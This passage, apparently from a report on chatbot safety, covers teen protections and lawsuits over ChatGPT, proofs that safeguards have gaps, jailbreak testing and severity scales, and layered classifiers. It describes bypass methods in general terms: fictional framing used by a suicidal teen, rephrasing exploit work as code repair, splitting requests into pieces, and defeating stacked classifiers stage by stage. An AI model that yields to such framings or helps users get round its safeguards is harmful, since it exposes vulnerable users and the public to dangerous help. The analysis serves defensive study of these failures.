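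Nobody would want a separate alert for each message, so two alerts for 541 prompts does not mean a failure rate of more than 99%. A parent needs one clear, timely warning. The second account triggered such a warning for two topics, but neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and no more alerts followed as the disclosures continued.

The institute infers from the two tests that alerts depend on a history of troubling conversations, not on how serious a single message is. That would be an important weakness, because a teenager who had only asked for help with homework could disclose a crisis without triggering an alert. But the accounts that produced alerts had both a longer history and more time since being linked, so either difference could explain the alerts. A better test would be to link new accounts, wait a few days and then hold a single explicit conversation.

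A more sensitive system would catch more of these conversations, but it would also send more parents false alarms. The institute says some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of similar disclosures. Those apps serve far fewer people than ChatGPT, which OpenAI claims has over a billion weekly users. The institute accepts that some difference is reasonable.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment was plainly not lenient, even though the institute gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected with OpenAI. Common Sense Media is not a neutral party, because it campaigns for children's safety online and wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that its safeguards work. OpenAI saw a draft and could point out factual errors, but had no control over the findings. The institute describes its methods in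 enough detail for others to repeat much of the work, which is a better reason to take the results seriously than either organisation's motives.

### Teenagers with adult accounts

All these protections depend on the account having the right age. The testers never had to prove the age they entered on ChatGPT, so a 13-year-old can register as an adult and go without the protections if the age estimate is wrong.

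The institute tested this with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, middle school classes, summer camps and needing their parents' permission, and some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the user's age in its replies, once correctly giving it as 13, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version.

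The result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy of defaulting to the safer version when in doubt. A week may not have been enough to estimate the users' ages, because the accounts were new and age estimation uses patterns that build up over time. Even so, a teenager can have many conversations in a week. A user's stated age is also much stronger evidence than the hours at which they use the app. OpenAI could respond to such statements by applying the teen settings until the user proved they were an adult, though this would inconvenience adults who mention a child's age or joke about their own.

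### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Slashdot's *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Role In Son's Suicide*, quoting the news site TechCrunch, calls it the first known wrongful death suit against the company. The parents are suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make even a careful manufacturer liable for a defective product.

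The family alleges that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, and that their son's death was a predictable result of its design. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also allege that OpenAI had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

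Press accounts of the suit said that Adam got past ChatGPT's safeguards by telling it that his questions were for a story. Many users present refused requests as fiction in the same way, but Adam was, by his parents' account, a boy in serious danger.

In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. To the extent that anything could count as a cause, OpenAI blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by Futurism. Its terms of use forbid users to bypass protective measures.

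In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI also objects that the family's complaint quoted selected parts of the chats and left out context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

OpenAI can cite the 100 referrals as evidence that the safeguard worked as intended and that Adam did not follow its advice. The family could argue that the chatbot was responding to signs of danger each time, so the company had 100 chances to do more. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's first parental controls the month after the family sued.

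At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered this case to proceed together with similar suits. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 of them. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). His approval did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or whether misuse is a valid defence.

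### Does a foreseeable bypass shift responsibility?

In California, misuse fully excuses a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. If the misuse was foreseeable, a jury can still assign part of the fault to the user and reduce the damages. The word "unforeseeable" in OpenAI's filing therefore matters a lot.

Of the words OpenAI used to describe Adam's use of ChatGPT, "unforeseeable" is the weakest. By 2024, Yu and colleagues had shown how common pretence was in jailbreak prompts. A company also doesn't forbid customers to bypass safeguards unless it expects some of them to try. OpenAI's statement that safeguards can weaken in long conversations helps the family less on this point. The company published it on the day they sued, so it doesn't show what OpenAI knew during Adam's conversations.

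The family has to prove more than that OpenAI could foresee the bypass. A pharmacist can foresee that a small child will try to open a medicine bottle, but the law requires only a cap that most small children cannot open. The family must persuade a court that OpenAI could have built a safer product at a reasonable cost, or that ChatGPT fell short of what customers expect. They must also persuade it that the defect contributed to the death, and OpenAI's evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant to that question whether or not the company could foresee the bypass.

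The user's age strengthens the case for holding the company responsible. AINews reports that OpenAI justifies its limits for teenagers partly by citing research on how they perceive risk and control impulses differently from adults. If these differences are a reason to restrict what a 16-year-old can ask, they are also a reason not to treat his bypass of the safeguards like that of an adult who knows the risks. Terms of use offer even less protection, since a contract is unlikely to deter someone in a suicidal crisis.

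There is an argument for judging a company by the precautions it took rather than holding it liable for every bypass it could foresee. Companies know that people reword requests and that some will succeed, so they would be liable for nearly every bypass. A company might respond by refusing all fiction about suicide, including requests from teenagers who write about it to make sense of a friend's death. Companies also cannot check who is typing, and parents and doctors have responsibilities of their own. These points do not make a predictable bypass the user's fault alone. A company that knows a single sentence about a story can unlock an answer has good reason to add a second safeguard for the users most at risk.

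A court may first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one, and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If a chatbot is a product, a well-developed and demanding body of liability law applies to it, according to slides from George Mason University (2026). If it is not, plaintiffs cannot use strict liability and have to rely on claims such as negligence, for which they must prove that the company was careless.

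A newer suit concerns alerts more than refusals. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents allege their son asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died in April 2026, and that nobody warned them. They say he had no history of mental health problems, which would make it harder for OpenAI to reuse its argument from the Raine case about earlier risk factors. No court has tested these claims yet. OpenAI promises alerts only to parents who have linked their accounts, and only in limited high-risk situations. If this family had not linked theirs, the question would be whether a company that can detect such a conversation must have another way to act on it.

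### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately, each in their own state's courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. Florida had sued in June.

The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people about the chatbot's safety, and of creating a public nuisance. They want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT deals with young users, and are seeking penalties, damages and the profits made from young people who were harmed,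 according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. It said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry rather than just one company.

These suits approach responsibility differently from the Raine case because a consumer protection claim depends largely on what a company told the public and whether it was true. OpenAI can argue that a teenager misused the chatbot, but that argument is weaker against the charge that it told parents the chatbot was safe. Whether the company had been open about how often its safeguards fail would matter more. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that the states also call the risks to teenagers foreseeable.

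Many of the alleged events may have happened before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The states argue that the added safeguards do not prove the chatbot is now safe enough. Common Sense Media's findings partly support the states, particularly on crisis referrals and age estimation, but also show that ChatGPT now refuses many of the most dangerous requests.

The suits are at an early stage. On 4 December 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the states' claims as allegations. Because each state sued in its own courts under its own law, the eight judges could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

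## Can any single safeguard be made impenetrable?

OpenAI told the eight states that no system can be perfect. As a company facing lawsuits, it has a reason to say so, but computer scientists have proved several versions of the claim. The proofs concern safeguards that leave the chatbot useful, since a chatbot that refuses every message never gives a harmful answer. They also depend on assumptions that real products only partly meet.

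### Training makes a behaviour rarer but does not remove it

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of components that write in different ways. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot learned to write from discreet booksellers and from gossips who give away endings. Safety training shrinks the gossips' share of the mixture to a small weight α, so the chatbot nearly always starts out discreet. But if a prompt reads like gossip, gossip becomes a more plausible continuation. The usual formula for updating odds on new evidence gives the size of the shift:

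odds of gossip after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P(prompt | gossip) / P(prompt | discreet)

If a gossip is twice as likely as a discreet bookseller to write each sentence of the prompt, each sentence doubles the odds in favor of the gossip. If α, the gossip component's starting weight, is one in a thousand, ten sentences make the odds about even. If further training makes the gossip component 1,000 times rarer, cutting α to one in a million, the user needs 20 sentences, only twice as many.

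Wolf and colleagues prove that if a model gives an unwanted behaviour any probability, some prompt will bring it out. They assume that the model behaves like a mixture of components, one of which produces the unwanted behaviour, and that a longer prompt can keep favouring that component. The proof does not show how to find the prompt, or that it would be short enough for a real chatbot to accept. It also leaves out classifiers, which could block the prompt before the model replies.

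The theory fits some of what happens in practice. A long conversation can hold more text that favours the unwanted component, which may be one reason ChatGPT's safeguards weakened over many messages. One refusal also seems to make another more likely, possibly because a refusal is text that a discreet bookseller would write.

### A harmful answer in harmless pieces

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied safeguards that judge a text by its meaning. Chatbots can write computer programs, and a theorem shows that no procedure can determine what every possible program will do. A classifier therefore cannot identify every harmful program and also allow every harmless one. The argument does not rule out a classifier that blocks every program it cannot assess, but such a classifier would block more harmless programs.

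Their argument about splitting a request is more relevant to ordinary chatbots. It shows that a safeguard that judges replies one at a time cannot stop a user from getting a forbidden answer in parts, if each part is harmless enough to permit and the user can put them together.

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much the user learns about the forbidden subject, regardless of how each reply looks. An example is the reader who asked what became of each suspect in the detective novel. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With six equally likely suspects, ruling out one gives the reader log₂(6/5) = 0.26 bits about the murderer. When only two suspects remain, ruling out one gives log₂(2/1) = 1 bit, although the question and the reply look much the same. Together, the five replies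 give 2.58 bits, the same amount as naming the murderer.

Even a chatbot that counted these bits would miss what the reader had learned elsewhere, for example from a review that ruled out three of the suspects. Glukhov and colleagues show that any guaranteed limit on what users can learn also makes the chatbot less useful, because the same facts have harmless uses.

Neither paper establishes how often people can do this with a real danger. The user has to know which pieces to ask for, recognise the wrong ones and fit the rest together, which is much easier for an expert than for a novice. The GAO investigators relied on outside sources and their own experience to assemble their plans. Splitting is therefore a bigger problem for safeguards against skilled attackers than against novices, and better refusals alone cannot solve it.

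### When the classifier is weaker than the model

A classifier has to check huge numbers of messages quickly and cheaply, so companies usually give it much less computing power than the model it guards. Anthropic describes its classifiers as smaller AI systems. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this claim in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

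Their proof uses cryptographic puzzles that take a known minimum amount of computing to solve. A model with enough computing time can recover a request hidden in such a puzzle. A classifier with less computing time cannot solve the puzzle, and cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. The researchers also describe a setting in which checking the model's replies is computationally infeasible.

The results rest on assumptions that cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. They also show that some models have this weakness, not that all do. A real chatbot might fail to solve the puzzle, or might solve it and then refuse the request it finds. A company could also block messages that its classifier cannot interpret. In the proof, this would block harmless prompts too, but in practice few honest users may send anything that looks like a puzzle.

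Ball and colleagues conclude that classifiers outside the model cannot make it safe on their own, however well developers design them. Kumari reports that OpenAI is instead developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals while it writes and can interrupt a harmful reply. Such a classifier may detect a request that a weaker outside system would miss, but the proof does not show that it would catch everything.

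A broader result appeared in June 2026. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had extended Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal systems in mathematics, to AI safeguards. He concluded that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt. The article's explanation, that finite rules cannot cover the infinitely many ways to ask for something, is too simple, because the single rule "refuse everything" covers them all. The difficulty is to block every harmful request and still answer the harmless ones.

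All these proofs concern whether a gap exists. Only testing can show how hard a gap is to find, which matters because one that takes a specialist a year to find is a very different risk from one that takes a teenager a minute.

### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

Developers often test a safeguard against a list of attacks compiled in advance. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Most of the defences failed, although developers had reported almost no successful attacks against many of the 12.

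A safeguard can score highly on a test and still have a serious weakness. Suppose there are ten broad ways to reword a request, and a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts that use nine of them but only half of those that use the tenth. If the test set contains only the nine, the safeguard scores 99.9%, and adding thousands more prompts of the same kinds would only make that figure more precise. If the test set covers all ten equally, the score is about 95%. A tester who notices the weak point and tries it five times has about a 97% chance of getting through at least once, provided the attempts are independent.

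Fixed tests also become easier to pass as developers study the failures, train the safeguard on similar prompts and run the test again. The score rises even if the safeguard has learned only those wordings. An adaptive tester uses each refusal to revise the next attempt, as a determined user would.

The testing organisation FAR.AI found in July 2026 that the choice of attacks can make an enormous difference. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or cybersecurity.

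| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert-guided ones were universal jailbreaks. A test that used only random attacks would have made the model look far safer than it was. The difference between the models also shows that companies can make known techniques much less effective, even if no safeguard is perfect.

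The two zeros don't mean that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were impenetrable. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum that a model can meet without being secure. Five days later, an AI Frontiers article co-written by FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Whoever found it had used a different approach from FAR.AI's search, which tried known techniques and found nothing.

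In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker's tests showed safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government had little time to decide how serious one bypass was, and no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was open to everyone, so keeping the model's most dangerous abilities from the public depended on its safeguards.

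In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. Its staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them, according to Anthropic, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, which Anthropic disputed. A report by researchers at Amazon had much greater consequences. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, they did this simply by rephrasing a security exercise as a request to repair code.

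After the government learned of the report, it ordered Anthropic on the afternoon of 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

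Most of what is public about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. The company said the letter gave no details of the national security concern, but that the company understood the government to believe someone had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Resilient Cyber describes the worry as offensive cyber capabilities reaching the wrong hands. The worry was reasonable because Anthropic itself considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could have given those abilities to anyone with an account, and officials may not have known at first whether Amazon's method would lead to one.

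Anthropic replied the same day that probably no company could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It had aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive to produce, and it kept customer data for 30 days so that it could monitor for successful ones. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, companies would have to stop releasing advanced models almost entirely.

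That argument is strong against a rule that any bypass justifies a recall, but weaker as a defence of a particular safeguard, because a company could make the same argument after a serious failure. The important question was how much Amazon's method had unlocked.

Anthropic tested this by giving the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All of the models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. The company concluded that the method had given access only to routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked as a precaution. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, though it admitted knowing few of the specifics.

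The exploit code complicates this account. Anthropic's first statement described only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and the company then mentioned the code on 30 June. Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5 say the classifiers should block the automatic generation of exploits, so the company seems to have wanted to block at least one of the outputs for reasons beyond extra caution. That makes it a genuine bypass, though it gave an attacker little if other models would write the same code.

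The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company said the few replies that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

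This figure measures how well a fix works against the attack that prompted it, so it gives little indication of how the classifier would handle a new attack. Anthropic reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Resilient Cyber says the centre also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement does not include that claim.

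### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that could help companies and governments settle such disputes. It had begun work on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers jailbreaks of safeguards against cyberattacks and scores them on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
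- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The total score places a jailbreak in one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) tiers, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each tier is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic treats the calculated tier as a minimum, so reviewers can raise it, for instance if a weakness will take a long time to fix, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

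Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes examples at both ends of the scale. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while an attack example available in common tutorials is rated CJS-0. The same jailbreak's rating can also change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but today it would add nothing because ordinary scanners detect it.

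The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar framework in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores each axis from 0 to 3 and uses slightly different names for three of them. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Severity and likelihood combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other scores can move that rating. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework until then.

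A hypothetical jailbreak shows how the scoring works. It lets a model find flaws in office printers somewhat faster than free tools can. It works on several brands but is useless for anything else. An amateur can use it after some practice, and someone has posted it on a public forum.

| Axis | What 0 means | What 3 means | Printer jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing tools | Similar to the model without safeguards | 1 |
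| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 3 |

The printer jailbreak scores 2 out of 6 for severity and 5 out of 6 for likelihood, for a total of 7 out of 12. Another reviewer might reasonably change one of the middle scores. If a free scanner later finds the same flaws just as quickly, the jailbreak will still work, but its capability gain will fall to 0 and the other scores will hardly matter.

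Two jailbreaks with the same total score can pose very different dangers. A jailbreak that gave experts almost everything the unprotected model could do, but was very hard to find, might score 3, 3, 1 and 0, which also adds up to 7. A government's hackers could do far more harm with it than with the printer jailbreak. This is a good reason to weight capability gain more heavily than the other axes.

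Measuring against existing tools makes sense, because blocking an answer achieves little if an attacker can get it as easily elsewhere. On Anthropic's own evidence, Amazon's finding would rate CJS-0, which supports the company's side of the dispute. But the comparison includes other companies' models, so if one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of better-protected models will receive lower ratings, even though attackers have gained overall.

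The scale also does not measure most of the harms to young users, because these frameworks were designed for cyberattacks. A teenager in crisis who gets past a refusal may receive information already on many websites. The capability gain would then be zero, but the danger comes from who receives the answer and when.

Resilient Cyber adds that the same jailbreak is much more serious in a system that controls a company's computers than in a customer service chatbot, because the danger depends on what the model can do. The newsletter compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The US government recently stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines because they don't show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether an exposed system contains it. The newsletter's author belongs to a group developing a competing scale for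 AI, which he would like the industry to adopt, but his criticism doesn't depend on whether it does.

### Who should judge the reports?

Even with a common scale, there is still the question of who applies it. Anthropic assessed Amazon's report about Fable 5, Anthropic's own product, and published its conclusion that the bypass was minor. It gave reasons and named the models it had compared, but outsiders could not check the comparison without the report.

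Gleave and the jailbreak researcher Rich Barton-Cooper argued in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that this is a general problem. Developers grade reports against criteria that researchers often cannot see, and a jailbreak that one company treats as severe may seem minor to another. Companies also advertise how well their models withstand testing, so they have an incentive to play down successful attacks.

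Researchers may struggle even to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper says he told xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Google, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and relies on reporting buttons in its products. According to the article, these buttons let a user flag a reply but not explain the technique that produced it.

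OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports about biological, chemical and similar weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Under Anthropic's agreement, they need the company's consent to discuss even a jailbreak it has fixed. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed would help attackers. After the fix, a general description carries much less risk, and continued silence mainly protects the company's reputation.

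After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a less restrictive programme for cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme does not pay and covers only Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks than about weapons because of outside pressure, since the risk from weapons is no smaller.

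FAR.AI wants developers to publish their grading criteria and let independent experts hear appeals. In the longer term, it proposes an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, simultaneously inform every affected company and the relevant government bodies, and allow publication once companies have had a limited time to make repairs. The clearinghouse would also publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long companies take to fix them. FAR.AI tests models for several developers and might gain work from such a system, but software security has used a similar arrangement since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began passing reports of flaws to the companies concerned.

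An independent body would have problems of its own. It would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal, and it would still need companies' help to test their safeguards properly. Companies may also hesitate to cooperate because a written record of known weaknesses could help someone who later sues them for negligence. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, but developers can choose whether to take part.

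## What do several safeguards achieve together, and at what cost?

If every safeguard has gaps, a company can use several whose gaps are in different places. This approach is called defence in depth, originally a military term for holding several lines so that an enemy who breaks through the first still faces the next.

The best-known image of this idea is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and medicine. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese that stops most dangers but has holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are mistakes people make on the spot, which Reason called active failures. Others come from earlier decisions about design or staffing, and he called these latent conditions. The holes also open, close and move over time.

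For a chatbot, training data with few examples in Welsh would be a latent condition, and a reviewer who dismisses a serious alert would be an active failure. A model update can close one hole and open another. The comparison with hospitals is limited because their safeguards mostly protect against dangers that arise by chance, while some chatbot users search for the holes on purpose.

### The arithmetic of combined safeguards

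Suppose a chatbot has three safeguards, and each misses 10% of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, the share of attempts that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 2% of attempts defeat all three at once, and that each safeguard still misses 10% overall. Those 2% are part of each safeguard's 10%, so on the other 98% of attempts each one misses 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8.2%. If the safeguards fail independently on those, the total is

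0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205, or 2.05%

About 20 times as many attempts get through, although testing each safeguard separately would give the same 10% in both cases. The table shows how two possible improvements would change the result. It also shows what the formula for repeated attempts gives for 100 fresh attempts, each with the same chance of success.

| Safeguards | Independent: one attempt | Independent: 100 attempts | 2% defeat the original three: one attempt | 2% defeat the original three: 100 attempts |
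|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that each miss 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 2.05% | 87% |
| The same three, improved to miss 5% each | 0.01% | 1% | 2.00% | 87% |
| The original three, plus a fourth that misses 50% independently | 0.05% | 5% | 1.03% | 64% |

When the safeguards share a weakness, halving each one's error rate achieves almost nothing unless it also fixes that weakness. Adding a mediocre fourth safeguard helps more, because it catches half of what the other three all miss.

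The general formula covers both cases:

P(all fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first failed) × P(third fails | first two failed)

The vertical bar means "given that". A company therefore has to test its second safeguard on attempts that got past the first, and its third on those that got past both. Multiplying three separate test results gives the right answer only if the failures are independent.

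### Why safeguards fail together

Similar training data is one reason safeguards can miss the same requests. If the model and a classifier have both learned from requests in the same few styles, an unfamiliar style may get past both. Companies can make this more likely by using one model to write training examples for several safeguards.

Another cause is missing context. The model and its classifiers may all read the same text, which can't prove that a security tester has the client's permission. A third or fourth classifier would have no more evidence than the first, but checking the tester's identity or reviewing several weeks of the account's activity would provide some.

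Layered safeguards can also become easier to defeat if their replies reveal which one acted. A three-digit combination lock has 1,000 possible settings, but if it clicks whenever one digit is right, a thief can find the digits separately in at most 30 tries. Similarly, a user who knows that the model answered and a classifier then blocked the reply can work on getting past the classifier next. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) showed in *STACK* that attackers can defeat layered systems one stage at a time. One proposed remedy is to hide which stage blocked a request.

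Fable 5's notices about blocked requests give attackers a clue, but hiding them would make it harder for honest users, such as programmers, to understand why a weaker model answered.

### Separate checks on the prompt and the reply

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives unusually detailed results for a layered system. The system adds two classifiers to the model, one that checks prompts and one that checks replies. The classifiers' training starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list allows a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas.

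The company uses Claude to help turn this list into a large number of example prompts and replies. It translates some of them into other languages and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, then trains the classifiers on the results. It also includes harmless questions, written by a contractor, to reduce false positives. When a new kind of attack appears, the company can revise the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

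Anthropic tested the system with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. Without classifiers, 86% of the attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with them 4.4% did. The classifiers therefore missed about 5% of the attacks that had already got past the model:

0.86 × 0.051 ≈ 0.044

This is the conditional rate that the general formula requires, so it is better evidence of the two layers' combined effect than a separate test of the classifiers would be. But the test used a fixed set of prompts, which tends to overstate protection.

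The system needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. It also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. This increase could be due to chance.

In a test of an earlier prototype of the system, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a single jailbreak that would make it answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, despite a prize of up to $15,000. However, the prototype was too expensive to run and refused too many harmless requests.

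The public tested the improved version for a week in February 2025, when 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The hours add up to nearly two years of full-time work for one person, but many people working in parallel needed less than a week.

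Anthropic points out that attacks were easier in the contest than they would be in practice. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. With a real product, it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those people found.

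### One check that reads both together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that further testing revealed. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer, harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer. Separate checks of the prompt and the reply are poor at detecting either, because the harm may be apparent only when the two are read together. For example, if a reader lists the suspects in a detective novel and asks a bookshop's chatbot which one did it, the reply "the third one" gives away the ending, but someone who saw only the reply would find nothing wrong with it.

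These attacks can also make the answers worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 32% under one attack and 49% under another. The loss varies so much between attacks that the researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the two checks with a single "exchange classifier". It reads the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches as the model writes it, always together with the prompt. This classifier was larger than the old reply checker, so the checks required 50% more computation.

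A smaller classifier reduced the compute needed by reading every exchange first and passing only the most suspicious 10% or so to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the smaller one uses a third of that, the average is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half of what the larger one would use if it read everything. Newer models and more efficient software reduced compute further.

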